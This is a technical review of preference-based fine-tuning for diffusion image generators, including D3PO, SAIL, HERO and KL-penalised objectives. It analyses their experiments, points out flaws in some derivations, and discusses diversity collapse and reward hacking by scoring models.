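On GenEval2, privileged selection scored 0.012 below ExploreNet, a difference well within the variation between ExploreNet's runs. But it needed twice as many images and ratings, and it scored below Flow-GRPO on both HPS versions and the aesthetic score. Learning where to put the noise therefore looks like the better use of ratings, provided there are enough of them to train the second network.

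Li and colleagues conclude that the shape of the noise matters more than its magnitude, and that adding more noise without shaping it lowers performance. In support of this, uniformly larger noise scored below Flow-GRPO on GenEval2, but it scored above Flow-GRPO on seven of the nine measures. The two on which it scored lower, GenEval2 and the language-model judge, use the same 80 test prompts, so they are not independent evidence that larger noise lowers performance.

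Larger uniform noise matched more of ExploreNet's gain on some measures than on others. It achieved about 80% of the gain over Flow-GRPO on GenEval, about half on ImageReward, and less than a tenth on the aesthetic score. It scored slightly higher than ExploreNet on HPS v2.1. The control has only one run, so small differences in either direction could be chance. The table shows that shaping the noise helps on most measures, but it does not show that magnitude is unimportant or harmful.

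The control was also an imperfect version of uniformly larger noise, because it raised the new noise without raising Flow-GRPO's matching correction for old noise. Its training images therefore contained more leftover noise than the sampler allows for. ExploreNet has the same mismatch, so the comparison between the two is fair. Raising Flow-GRPO's noise setting from 0.7 to about 0.99 would adjust both parts and better test the effect of magnitude alone, but the paper does not include that run.

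The learned scales weight the policy update as well as the noise, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The exact policy gradient for an element with noise scale $s$ would use $z/(s\,\sigma_t\sqrt h)$. ExploreNet keeps the formula for ordinary noise, which gives $s z/(\sigma_t\sqrt h)$, or $s^2$ times as much. An element with a scale of 2 counts four times as much as it should in the update, and one with a scale of 0.5 counts a quarter as much. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster learning in the influential channels rather than from more varied images, and none of the controls separates these two effects.

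### What human raters preferred

Three graduate student volunteers compared images from the original model, Flow-GRPO and ExploreNet for 72 prompts. Each judged 216 pairs without knowing which model made which image. With ties counted as half a win, ExploreNet won 67.2% of its comparisons, Flow-GRPO 45.0% and the original model 37.7%.

ExploreNet's 67.2% win rate combines its results against both other models. Against Flow-GRPO alone, it won 66.4% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 58.6% to 74.1%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. Flow-GRPO's advantage over the original model was less certain, with a win rate of 56.5% and an interval from 48.6% to 64.4%, even though its GenEval2 score was more than twice the original model's.

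The annotators often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on 64.4% of image pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between the images at random. All three agreed on 47.7%. The interval for ExploreNet's lead accounts for variation in the prompts but not in the annotators. There were only three annotators, so a different group might prefer ExploreNet by a smaller or larger margin.

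## Learning from people with few ratings

One person rating an image every half second would need about 320 hours without a pause to give the 2.3 million ratings of the full ExploreNet run. Methods that rely on human raters get only a few hundred or a few thousand labels per task, so the generator has to learn more from each one.

### Preferences without a separate reward model

A reward model needs many ratings before it is useful. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models, skips that stage and trains the generator on the comparisons themselves. It starts from a result given earlier: the best generator $p^*$ under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

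$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c),$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for the images it makes more often than the reference model does. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but it is the same for two images made for the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$, the loss is

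$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

At the start of training, the generator is identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred image twice as likely and the rejected image half as likely. With $\beta=1$, the implied chance that a person prefers the first image rises from 50% to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because its gradient is scaled by the remaining 20%, down from 50% at the start.

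A diffusion model does not reveal $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, so an image version of DPO needs a substitute. Diffusion-DPO, an offline method, uses the denoising error. In the notation of He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, the implied reward of an image is, up to a constant,

$$r(x,c)\approx-\frac\beta2\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\Big).$$

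To evaluate an image's implied reward, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image and compares how well the fine-tuned model and the reference model predict that noise. The implied reward is high if the fine-tuned model predicts the noise better.

### D3PO: comparisons on fresh images

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected new comparisons during training. Their method, D3PO, is therefore online, although one survey lists it as offline.

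D3PO treats each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does. Memory is the practical reason. A rollout has 20 to 50 latents, and Yang and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a whole rollout at once would take more than 100 gigabytes. D3PO instead applies the loss to one step at a time:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right).$$

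Each step has a normal distribution, so each logarithm has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

This is positive when the fine-tuned model's mean is closer than the reference's to the latent that the sampler produced. The update moves the means towards the path of the preferred image and away from that of the rejected one. A person judges only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every step of the preferred rollout was better than the matching step of the rejected rollout. This assigns credit as coarsely as standard Flow-GRPO, which gives every step equal credit.

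The D3PO derivation leaves the constant $Z$ out of its formula for the optimal policy, and the paper does not mention the gap this creates. In ordinary DPO, $Z$ cancels because both images share a prompt. In D3PO, it also depends on the current latent. The two rollouts start from the same initial noise, so the constants cancel at the first step, but from the second step on the latents differ and the constants generally do too. The loss can still work as a practical rule, but the claim that it is equivalent to learning the best reward model first does not hold for the later steps.

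In tests with automatic ratings, D3PO performed almost as well as methods that used the full scores, although it used only which of two images scored higher. The objectives were file size and the LAION aesthetic score, with five training runs each.

People supplied the ratings in the other experiments. In each of five rounds, they sorted 1,000 images for the prompt "1 hand" into normal and deformed. A similar experiment on anime characters ranked every undeformed image above every deformed one, with no ranking inside either set. Seven labeled images for one prompt give $3\times4=12$ usable pairs if three are normal, but none if all seven are deformed. If 12% of the hands are normal, close to the rate that Hiranaka and colleagues later measured for the original model, about 41% of groups would have no normal hand if the seven images were independent. The images share their initial noise, which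 makes them more alike and probably raises that figure.

D3PO's experiment on prompt alignment needed far more human work. In each of ten rounds, sixteen evaluators compared one pair of images for each of 4,000 prompts, making 40,000 comparisons in total. Five other raters chose among images from four models on 300 test prompts, and picked D3PO's 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for reward-weighted training and 14.7% for the original model. D3PO doesn't require training a reward model, but it may still need many human comparisons.

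### Which two images to show

Both methods learn only from the differences between the images in a pair, so what they can learn about a rater depends on which images are paired. In the lighthouse example, comparing two shore views with slightly different sky colours can refine the estimate of a rater's preference about skies. Comparing a shore view with an aerial view can reveal a preference about composition that no comparison between shore views would reveal.

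The Bradley-Terry model puts numbers on this. Suppose a single feature separates two images by a distance $d$, and its unknown weight in the person's taste is $w$. The information that one answer carries about $w$, in the statistical sense that sets how precisely one can estimate it, is

$$P(1-P)\,d^2,\qquad P=\frac1{1+e^{-wd}}.$$

With $w=1$, a pair at distance 0.1 provides 0.0025 units of information and a pair at distance 1 provides 0.197, about as much information as 79 of the near-duplicate pairs. The rater's choice between near-duplicates is almost a coin toss, but most of that uncertainty comes from the rater's indifference. At distance 5 the information falls to 0.166, because the outcome is nearly certain in advance. Very different images also usually differ in several ways at once. If a rater prefers a clear aerial view to a foggy shore view, we can't tell whether the view or the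 weather mattered.

D3PO's experiments without a reward model lean towards refinement over exploration. All seven images for a prompt start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise the sampler adds later. This may help with hands, since comparing two similar hands with different finger counts isolates the defect. But it is a poor way to find out that someone would prefer a different composition.

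A language-model study suggests that the most useful kind of preference pair changes during training. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on either answers from an existing dataset or fresh answers from the model itself. A preference model, not people, labelled both. In the first round, Llama-3's win rate rose 9.5 points with fresh answers and 3.1 with existing ones, while Zephyr's rose 5.6 points with fresh answers and 12.7 with existing ones. After training on the existing answers, however, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from fresh answers and only 3.0 from a second round of existing ones.

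Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, an early stage when diverse pairs help most and a later stage when high-quality pairs do. For an image generator, that would mean exploring first and refining afterwards. The pattern fits Llama-3 and Zephyr, but the smaller Phi-2 gained almost nothing from either source, and none of these experiments involved images.

### Letting the reference model move

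The reference model also limits the search. With an exact DPO solution, the generator never moves further from the reference than $\exp(r/\beta)$ allows. D3PO loosens this limit in its human-rated runs by making each round's fine-tuned model the reference for the next. If every round solved its objective exactly for the same reward, then after $k$ rounds the generator would be

$$p_k(x\mid c)\propto p_0(x\mid c)\exp\left(\frac{k\,r(x,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

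In the earlier example of two equally common images with rewards 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, training with a fixed reference stops at a ratio of 2.7 to 1. If the reference is updated to the current model after each round, the ratio reaches 148 to 1 after five rounds. The penalty still limits how much the model changes in each round, but it no longer ties the result to the original model.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, modify Diffusion-DPO by updating the reference model in a controlled way during training. They report that this helps the search for better solutions while keeping training stable. They also correct an imbalance in how much the model learns at different noise levels. With both changes, they report better results than Diffusion-DPO on human-preference benchmarks.

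They call the reference updates exploration because a moving reference lets the weights reach generators that a fixed one would rule out. But the updates add no ratings of unfamiliar images, since Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed dataset. In an online method, they could help indirectly, because a generator that has moved further makes different images for people to rate. The updates also carry a risk, because when the reward is wrong, five rounds multiply the error in the formula's exponent by five.

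### SAIL: pairs that the generator labels itself

SAIL stretches a small human dataset by using DPO's implied reward as a judge. He and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs at random from the 851,293 human comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2, about 6%, and trained a first model on them with Diffusion-DPO. After that, no person rated anything. Each later round has four steps:

1. The current model makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts.
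2. The implied reward scores each image, averaged over ten random draws of noise and noise level.
3. The highest and lowest of the eight become a preferred and a rejected image.
4. DPO trains on these pairs mixed with some of the original human ones. The current model is both the starting point and the new reference.

The scores in step 2 depend on tiny differences in how much fine-tuning lowers the squared error on each image. He et al. set $\beta$ to 5,000, so if the error falls by 0.0004 more on one image than on another, the implied chance of preferring the first is 73%.

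The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Only scoring models judged them.

| Model | Human pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.013 | 20.62 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the seed pairs | 50,000 | 0.072 | 20.80 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, three self-labelled rounds | 50,000 | 0.233 | 21.00 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
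| Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset | 851,293 | 0.206 | 21.07 | 5.48 | 26.57 |

The self-labelled rounds account for about two thirds of the gain in ImageReward and half of the gain in PickScore. He and colleagues conclude that SAIL beats full-data training with 6% of the labels, but it does not do so on PickScore, even with the larger model SDXL (22.51 against 22.59). This matters because PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons, so of the four scores it most closely reflects the preferences of the people whose choices supplied the seed data.

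A model can improve by training on its own preference labels, even though self-labelled rounds add no information about what people like. These rounds apply the preferences already learned to new prompts and to images from the current model, and push the generator further toward those preferences. The extra training may matter as much as using few human labels. When He and colleagues started from the full dataset instead, two self-labelled rounds still raised ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.430.

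Choosing the best and worst of eight is exploitation, since it favours pairs with a large gap in implied reward. A method with a human rater would instead ask about the pairs it was unsure of. SAIL has no human rater, and its own labels for such pairs would often be wrong. In practice the choice made little difference. After one round, ImageReward was 0.114 with best-and-worst pairs and 0.106 with random ones.

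The human pairs in the mixture stabilize the process. Without them, PickScore fell from 20.89 in the first round to 20.86 in the second. ImageReward and HPS still rose, but by less than with mixing. He and colleagues also saw images from different starting noise become similar as the model's own reward scores rose.

### HERO: from three kinds of label to a reward

SAIL's seed set of 50,000 comparisons is small compared with Pick-a-Pic, but it is still more than one person could label just to get a particular kind of image. HERO, the method behind the black-cat experiment, works with 512 labels, or about five minutes of rating.

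A small network learns to arrange the images by the evaluator's good, bad and best labels. It takes the finished latent $z_0$ of an image, passes it through three convolutional layers and one further layer, and returns a list of 4,096 numbers, the embedding $E(z_0)$. The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls some images together and pushes others apart. With $S$ for the cosine similarity of two embeddings after a further small network, the loss for one good and one bad image is

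$$\max\big\{S(\text{best},\text{bad})-S(\text{best},\text{good})+0.5,\;0\big\}.$$

If the good image has a similarity of 0.6 to the best and the bad one 0.3, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the good image leads by 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one. That version would be right for a distance.)

The reward of each image is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best image:

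$$R(z_0)=\frac{E(z_0)\cdot E(z_0^{\text{best}})}{\lVert E(z_0)\rVert\,\lVert E(z_0^{\text{best}})\rVert}.$$

The best image gets a reward of 1. A good image that resembles it gets a higher reward than a good image that barely passed, so the reward includes distinctions the evaluator never stated. HERO avoids a large pretrained reward model, but it uses a network that turns images into predicted ratings, which is a reward model in the ordinary sense, and trains it further in every round. Hiranaka and colleagues nevertheless write that this approach avoids training a reward model.

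The design was tested on the prompt "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water", with 512 labels and 200 test images per version.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 40% |
| 1 for good or best, 0 for bad | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, without the learned embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the learned embedding | 82% |
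| Similarity to the best image, with the learned embedding (HERO) | 91% |

Plain good/bad rewards account for most of the improvement. The embedding alone adds six points, which could be due to chance with 200 images per version, and measuring similarity to the single best image adds nine. Using that similarity makes the reward more exploitative, because a good picture of another kind scores lower than a good picture of the favourite kind.

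HERO then uses these rewards in a DDPO update. To save time, it computes the update for only about the last five denoising steps, which cut the training time per round on the hand task from 595 to 150 seconds. These late steps mostly determine details. Because all steps share the same weights, the update can also affect the early steps, but only indirectly. HERO's other mechanism therefore determines much of the composition.

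### Starting new images near the liked ones

HERO draws entirely fresh initial noise only in the first round. Afterwards, it takes the saved noise $z_T$ of an image the evaluator liked in the previous round and adds a little new noise to it. With $b$ for the best-image ratio and $n$ for the number of good images, the distribution of starts is

$$b\;\mathcal N\big(z_T^{\text{best}},\,0.1\,I\big)+\frac{1-b}{n}\sum_{\text{good}}\mathcal N\big(z_T^{\text{good}},\,0.1\,I\big).$$

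A new start has a correlation of about 0.95 with the one it came from, so the new picture tends to keep the same composition. The ratio $b$ controls exploitation. At $b=1$, all 64 new images come from one favourite, while at $b=0$ every good image supplies an equal share of the starts. At $b=0.5$ with 20 good images, the best one supplies about 34 of the 64 starts and each of the others supplies between one and two.

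Even with $b=0$, HERO explores only among compositions that have already produced good images. After the first round, it never draws starting noise from the full range, so if a round has no good example of some kind of image, that kind can return only by chance, through the small perturbations or the sampler's own noise. In the lighthouse example, if the first batch had no good aerial view, HERO would be very unlikely to find one later.

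The black-cat comparison of $b=0.5$ with $b=1$ also included three runs with $b=0$.

| Best-image ratio $b$ | Final success rate | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Similar to $b=1$ | Less likely to settle on a poor result |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | Highest final success rate |
| 1 | 70.8% | Large differences between runs early on |

When $b=1$, an evaluator who picks a slightly flawed image in the first round steers every later image toward that image, which may explain the early instability.

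A fourth set of runs used ordinary random starting noise throughout. Hiranaka and colleagues present these runs as evidence that reusing liked noise speeds up learning, but the sentence reporting the result is garbled. Its literal meaning is that learning from random starts was not significantly slower.

The formula adds 0.1 to the variance of the starting noise each round, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The variance begins at 1, so unless the program rescales the noise, the eighth round would start with a standard deviation of 1.3, although the generator learned to denoise from a standard deviation of 1. The paper's argument that the starting noise stays close to ordinary noise covers only one round.

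### The hand test

For the prompt "1 hand", evaluators labelled 128 images in each of nine rounds, 1,152 in all. They counted a hand as normal if it had five fingers, exactly one of them a thumb, in a possible pose. HERO produced 34.2% normal hands, averaged over eight runs. The published figure for D3PO is 33.3% after about 5,000 labels. The original model produced 11.9%, and a prompt rewritten by GPT-4 gave 7.5%.

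Hiranaka and colleagues describe HERO as four times as efficient as D3PO in its use of human labels. They estimate that choosing the best image in each round takes as much effort as up to 20 ordinary labels. Including that effort, HERO used the equivalent of 1,332 labels, and the ratio is 3.8. A larger concern is that they did not rerun D3PO, so different people judged the two methods' images of hands, and whether a bent thumb looks natural is partly a matter of opinion.

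DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures, reached 28% with even less human input. Its examples here were the four images that an evaluator had picked as the best of the first batch. HERO's further rounds of labelling added about six points to that result, but two thirds of the hands it generated were still wrong.

### Four prompts with 512 labels each

The other prompts were "photo of one blue rose in a vase", the black cat in a cardboard box, the narcissus, and "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". Three evaluators each trained one HERO model per prompt. The table shows the percentage of successful images. Two of the alternatives, GPT-4's rewritten prompts and DDPO with PickScore as the rater, used no new human labels. DDPO ran for 50 rounds, compared with eight for HERO.

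| Prompt | Original model | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| Black cat | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountain | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

HERO has the highest average on every prompt, but its lead varies by task. The cat prompt gives the strongest reason to collect labels, because rewriting it made the results worse and four example pictures helped little. For the mountains, rewriting the prompt raised success from 41.2% to 93.8% without any ratings. The rewritten prompt includes the window frame and reflections of the carriage interior, so the original model could evidently draw the scene when it was described explicitly. The 512 labels added at most another six percentage points there.

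DreamBooth is also a stronger baseline on the narcissus task than it appears from the table. It scored 85.4% in the main experiment, with considerable variation between evaluators. In a separate test of prompt wordings, it scored 95%, above HERO's average, with the wording chosen for the main experiment.

The PickScore column shows that training with a general reward model left the generator slightly worse on the mountain prompt than before. Five minutes of one person's labels gave better results than this model, which was trained on 584,000 comparisons by other people. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in front of it, so a model of general taste would work against this request.

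### What a HERO model depends on

Each HERO model learns from one prompt, but some of what it learns carries over to related prompts. One evaluator preferred green mountains and another snowy ones, and both preferences reappeared in pictures for "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill". In a second test, evaluators trained a model on one suggestive prompt to avoid nudity, and the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. The paper does not test whether a model trained on cats gets better or worse at unrelated prompts.

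Each evaluator rated images to train a HERO model, then judged which images from that model and every other method counted as successes. The success conditions were written in advance, which limits the influence of personal taste, but the paper does not mention hiding which method made each image. Someone who has spent eight rounds teaching a model may be lenient with its images. HERO came first with all three evaluators, but three people are too few to show how it would do with a wider group.

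Using a trained model also requires the noise saved during its training. Hiranaka and colleagues generate the final images from starting noise close to that of the liked images, and both transfer tests did the same. The published results don't include a trained HERO model that starts from ordinary noise or the original model starting from the saved noise. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the 75% on the cat comes from the new weights and how much from favourable starting noise. If most of it came from the noise, a user who generated images from ordinary noise would see a much smaller improvement.

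*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a small set of visual preference dimensions shared by all users, then fits a reward to each user's past pairwise choices. It uses that reward to steer a frozen diffusion model during denoising instead of training a separate generator for each person. A new user needs to give little feedback because other people's choices have already fixed the dimensions. Because the generator is frozen, a user's answers can make new kinds of image more likely only through the steering.

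### PAPA and EPAPA

*PAPA* (personalized active preference alignment; Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a diffusion model directly on feedback that arrives during the interaction. Like D3PO, it has no separate reward model. The motivating use is recommender systems, such as a shop's, which have to become useful without first collecting thousands of labels from each customer.

The method takes its inspiration from variational inference, a way of approximating a distribution that one cannot sample from directly. In the usual form of that idea, the target is the distribution of images given that the user likes them:

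$$p(x\mid\text{liked})\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,P(\text{liked}\mid x).$$

Training adjusts $p_\theta$ to reduce its divergence from this target. For the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p(\cdot\mid\text{liked}))$, that is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log P(\text{liked}\mid x)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\text{pre}}),$$

which is the familiar KL-penalised objective with $\log P(\text{liked}\mid x)$ as the reward and a penalty weight of 1. Suppose a generator draws ten kinds of clothing equally often, and a user likes 90% of boots and 10% of everything else. The target then contains 50% boots, up from 10%, and keeps some of every other kind. Variety survives in this target because the user's liking is uncertain, and no bonus for exploration is involved.

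Sarkar and colleagues derive a second version, EPAPA, from their theoretical analysis. They report that it needs less computation and fine-tunes faster. However, needing less computation doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer ratings, which are scarcer than computation when a person has to supply them.

Sarkar and colleagues describe their experiments as class-conditioned and fine-grained alignment tasks. Their public code covers MNIST digits and fashion datasets, and its documentation shows samples from PAPA beside those from D3PO. Choosing among known classes is much simpler than judging images in the HERO text-to-image experiments, where evaluators had to check reflections in water and the view from a train. The documentation does not state whether people or a program supplied the feedback. For a task such as "prefer sevens", a program could give every label without error, which no human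 rater does.

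## Loss of variety and reward hacking

In the clothing example, the generator kept making garments other than boots because its objective included a KL penalty. Many methods use a weaker penalty or none, and their images tend to become more alike during training, which is called diversity collapse. Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which training raises the reward model's score without bringing the images closer to what people want. Scoring models supplied the ratings in all the experiments below.

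### Why average reward favours one kind of image

Suppose a generator makes two kinds of image for a prompt, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. If it makes the first kind with probability $w$, its average reward is

$$0.8\,w + 0.6\,(1-w) = 0.6 + 0.2\,w.$$

This is highest at $w=1$, and it still would be if the gap were 0.002 instead of 0.2, because the objective does not reward keeping the second kind.

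When two kinds of output have the same reward, every mixture of them has the same average reward, even if it contains only one kind. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for language models. Maximising the average therefore does not prevent collapse, and chance can remove one kind, as it could with the aerial views of the lighthouse. Exact ties are rare. If 51% of people prefer shore views to aerial views, the Bradley-Terry model gives shore views a reward only 0.04 higher. A generator that maximises average reward would still make only shore views, even though people are almost evenly split.

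In their paper on DiverseGRPO, Liu and colleagues describe how the shares change during training. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, then

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k(t)\propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}.$$

Kinds of image with above-average rewards gain share, which raises the average reward that other kinds must exceed to grow. If two kinds with rewards 0.8 and 0.6 start with equal shares, the ratio of their shares is 1.5 to 1 at $t=2$ and 55 to 1 at $t=20$. The equation is idealised because it treats the kinds as separate, although one network generates them all.

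### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the best mixture. With $\alpha$ for its weight (the $\beta$ of some earlier formulas), the objective for one prompt is

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\alpha\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The optimum stated earlier reweights the reference,

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

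Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\alpha\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\alpha\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels the reference and leaves

$$J(p)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

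For two images A and B, the constant $Z$ cancels, and the odds are

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The table applies this to two kinds that the reference makes equally often, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.

| $\alpha$ | Odds for the first kind | Average reward | Batches of eight with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.720 | 98% |
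| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.746 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.776 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 0.796 | 14% |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average reward by only 0.02 but makes the second kind rare. If both kinds had a reward of 0.8, the optimum would keep them equally common at every $\alpha$.

These odds match those in the equation for training time when $t=1/\alpha$. In the idealised case, stopping unpenalised training early therefore gives the same mixture as training to the optimum with a penalty.

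*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because $p^*$ gives some probability to every output that the reference can produce. This guarantee is weak: at $\alpha=0.05$, the second kind still has some probability, but 86% of batches contain only one kind.

A very small penalty leads to a different optimum than no penalty. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that as the penalty's weight $\alpha$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring image that the pretrained model can make. With $\alpha$ exactly zero, the highest-scoring image may be one that the pretrained model would never make, and the reward model's scores are unreliable for such images.

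### Why the penalty may fail to keep variety

The penalty is small even when a generator stops making a whole kind of image. If it drops one of two equally common kinds, the divergence rises only to $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\alpha=0.05$, the penalty is 0.035, while average reward in the example rises by 0.1. Reversing the divergence, to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\Vert p_\theta)$, would make the penalty infinite. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a method called DDRL uses this reversed form, with real training data in place of the reference model. The survey reports that DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations.

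Training may also miss the optimum. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the penalty's gradient, like the reward's, comes only from images the current generator makes. When a batch contains only shore views, the penalty can push the generator away from them but cannot direct it toward the aerial views it has lost.

If the network cannot represent $p^*$, the formula for $J$ shows that the best available generator is the one with the smallest divergence from $p^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small penalty weight $\alpha$ then favours very narrow generators, though it calls this a qualitative prediction. For example, suppose one available generator makes many kinds of image and succeeds 95% of the time, while another repeats a single image that always succeeds. If the second generator's divergence from the reference is larger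 by 5, it has the higher $J$ whenever $0.05>5\alpha$, or $\alpha<0.01$.

### Three failures that can occur separately

If the images generated during training vary too little, the ratings cover few kinds of image, and the method may miss better ones. D3PO started all seven images for a prompt from the same noise, and HERO, when its best-image ratio is high, starts most images from noise close to that of one favourite. A model trained on such similar batches may still make varied images from ordinary noise.

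The finished model can also lack variety even when the images generated during training were varied. A method may try many kinds of image, find the best one, and only then concentrate on it. The loss of variety then affects only the model's users, because the ratings already covered many kinds of image. Strong guidance at generation time can also reduce variety in a model trained with weak guidance.

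A generator can lose variety even when the reward is accurate. If a user wants only snowy mountains and the ratings reflect this, a generator that makes only snowy mountains has lost variety without reward hacking. Reward hacking can also occur while the compositions stay varied, for example when a generator oversaturates the colours in every image because this raises the reward.

The form of reward hacking depends on the reward. According to the survey, one study found that aesthetic and preference rewards led to excessive styling, such as oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. Rewards for matching the prompt led to deformed objects, such as letters distorted until a text-recognition program scored them higher.

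### How exploration can make reward hacking worse

A wider search finds more images that the reward model overrates. Suppose several images are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest-scoring of eight images then has an expected error of about $1.4\sigma$, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about $3.2\sigma$. Exploration also produces unfamiliar images, for which $\sigma$ is probably larger.

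Exploration can correct these errors when a human rates the new images, because the new ratings expose them. When a fixed scoring model supplies the ratings, scoring an overrated image again gives the same wrong score, and the update makes the diffusion model generate such images more often. An uncertainty bonus is therefore useful only if someone with better judgement than the scoring model will rate the uncertain images.

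According to the survey, GARDO, a method for training with scoring models, puts an extra penalty on images whose reward is highly uncertain, rather than giving them a bonus. It also gradually updates the reference model during training and adds a reward for variety.

The noise used for exploration can itself lead to reward hacking. The survey describes an analysis in which excess noise from the training sampler leaves artifacts in the images, which a reward model may score as fine texture. Coefficients-preserving sampling addresses this by matching the amounts of signal and noise at each step, so that the finished image contains less leftover noise.

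### Entropy-regularized control

Uehara and colleagues designed a method called ELEGANT to reach $p^*$ with a diffusion model. It adds a learned correction $u$ to the direction in which the pretrained model moves the latent, and it also learns a new distribution $\nu$ of initial noise in place of the original $\nu_{\text{ini}}$. The objective is

$$\mathbb E\left[r(x_T)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\int_0^T\frac{\lVert u(t,x_t)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2(t)}\,dt-\alpha\log\frac{\nu(x_0)}{\nu_{\text{ini}}(x_0)}\right],$$

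where $x_0$ is the initial noise and $x_T$ the finished image. (The paper's version also halves the last term, but its formula for the best $\nu$ requires the full weight.)

Changing the distribution of initial noise matters because the noise partly determines the image. Suppose half of all noise samples lead to a kind of image with reward 0.8 and half to a kind with reward 0.6. Drawing the first half more often reaches the target proportions with the smallest penalty. If the noise distribution is fixed, the network must redirect some paths from one kind of image to the other, which incurs a larger penalty.

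Training has three stages:

1. The pretrained model generates images from many starts, and a small network learns to predict the reward from the start alone.
2. A second diffusion process learns to produce starts with high predicted rewards, subject to the penalty.
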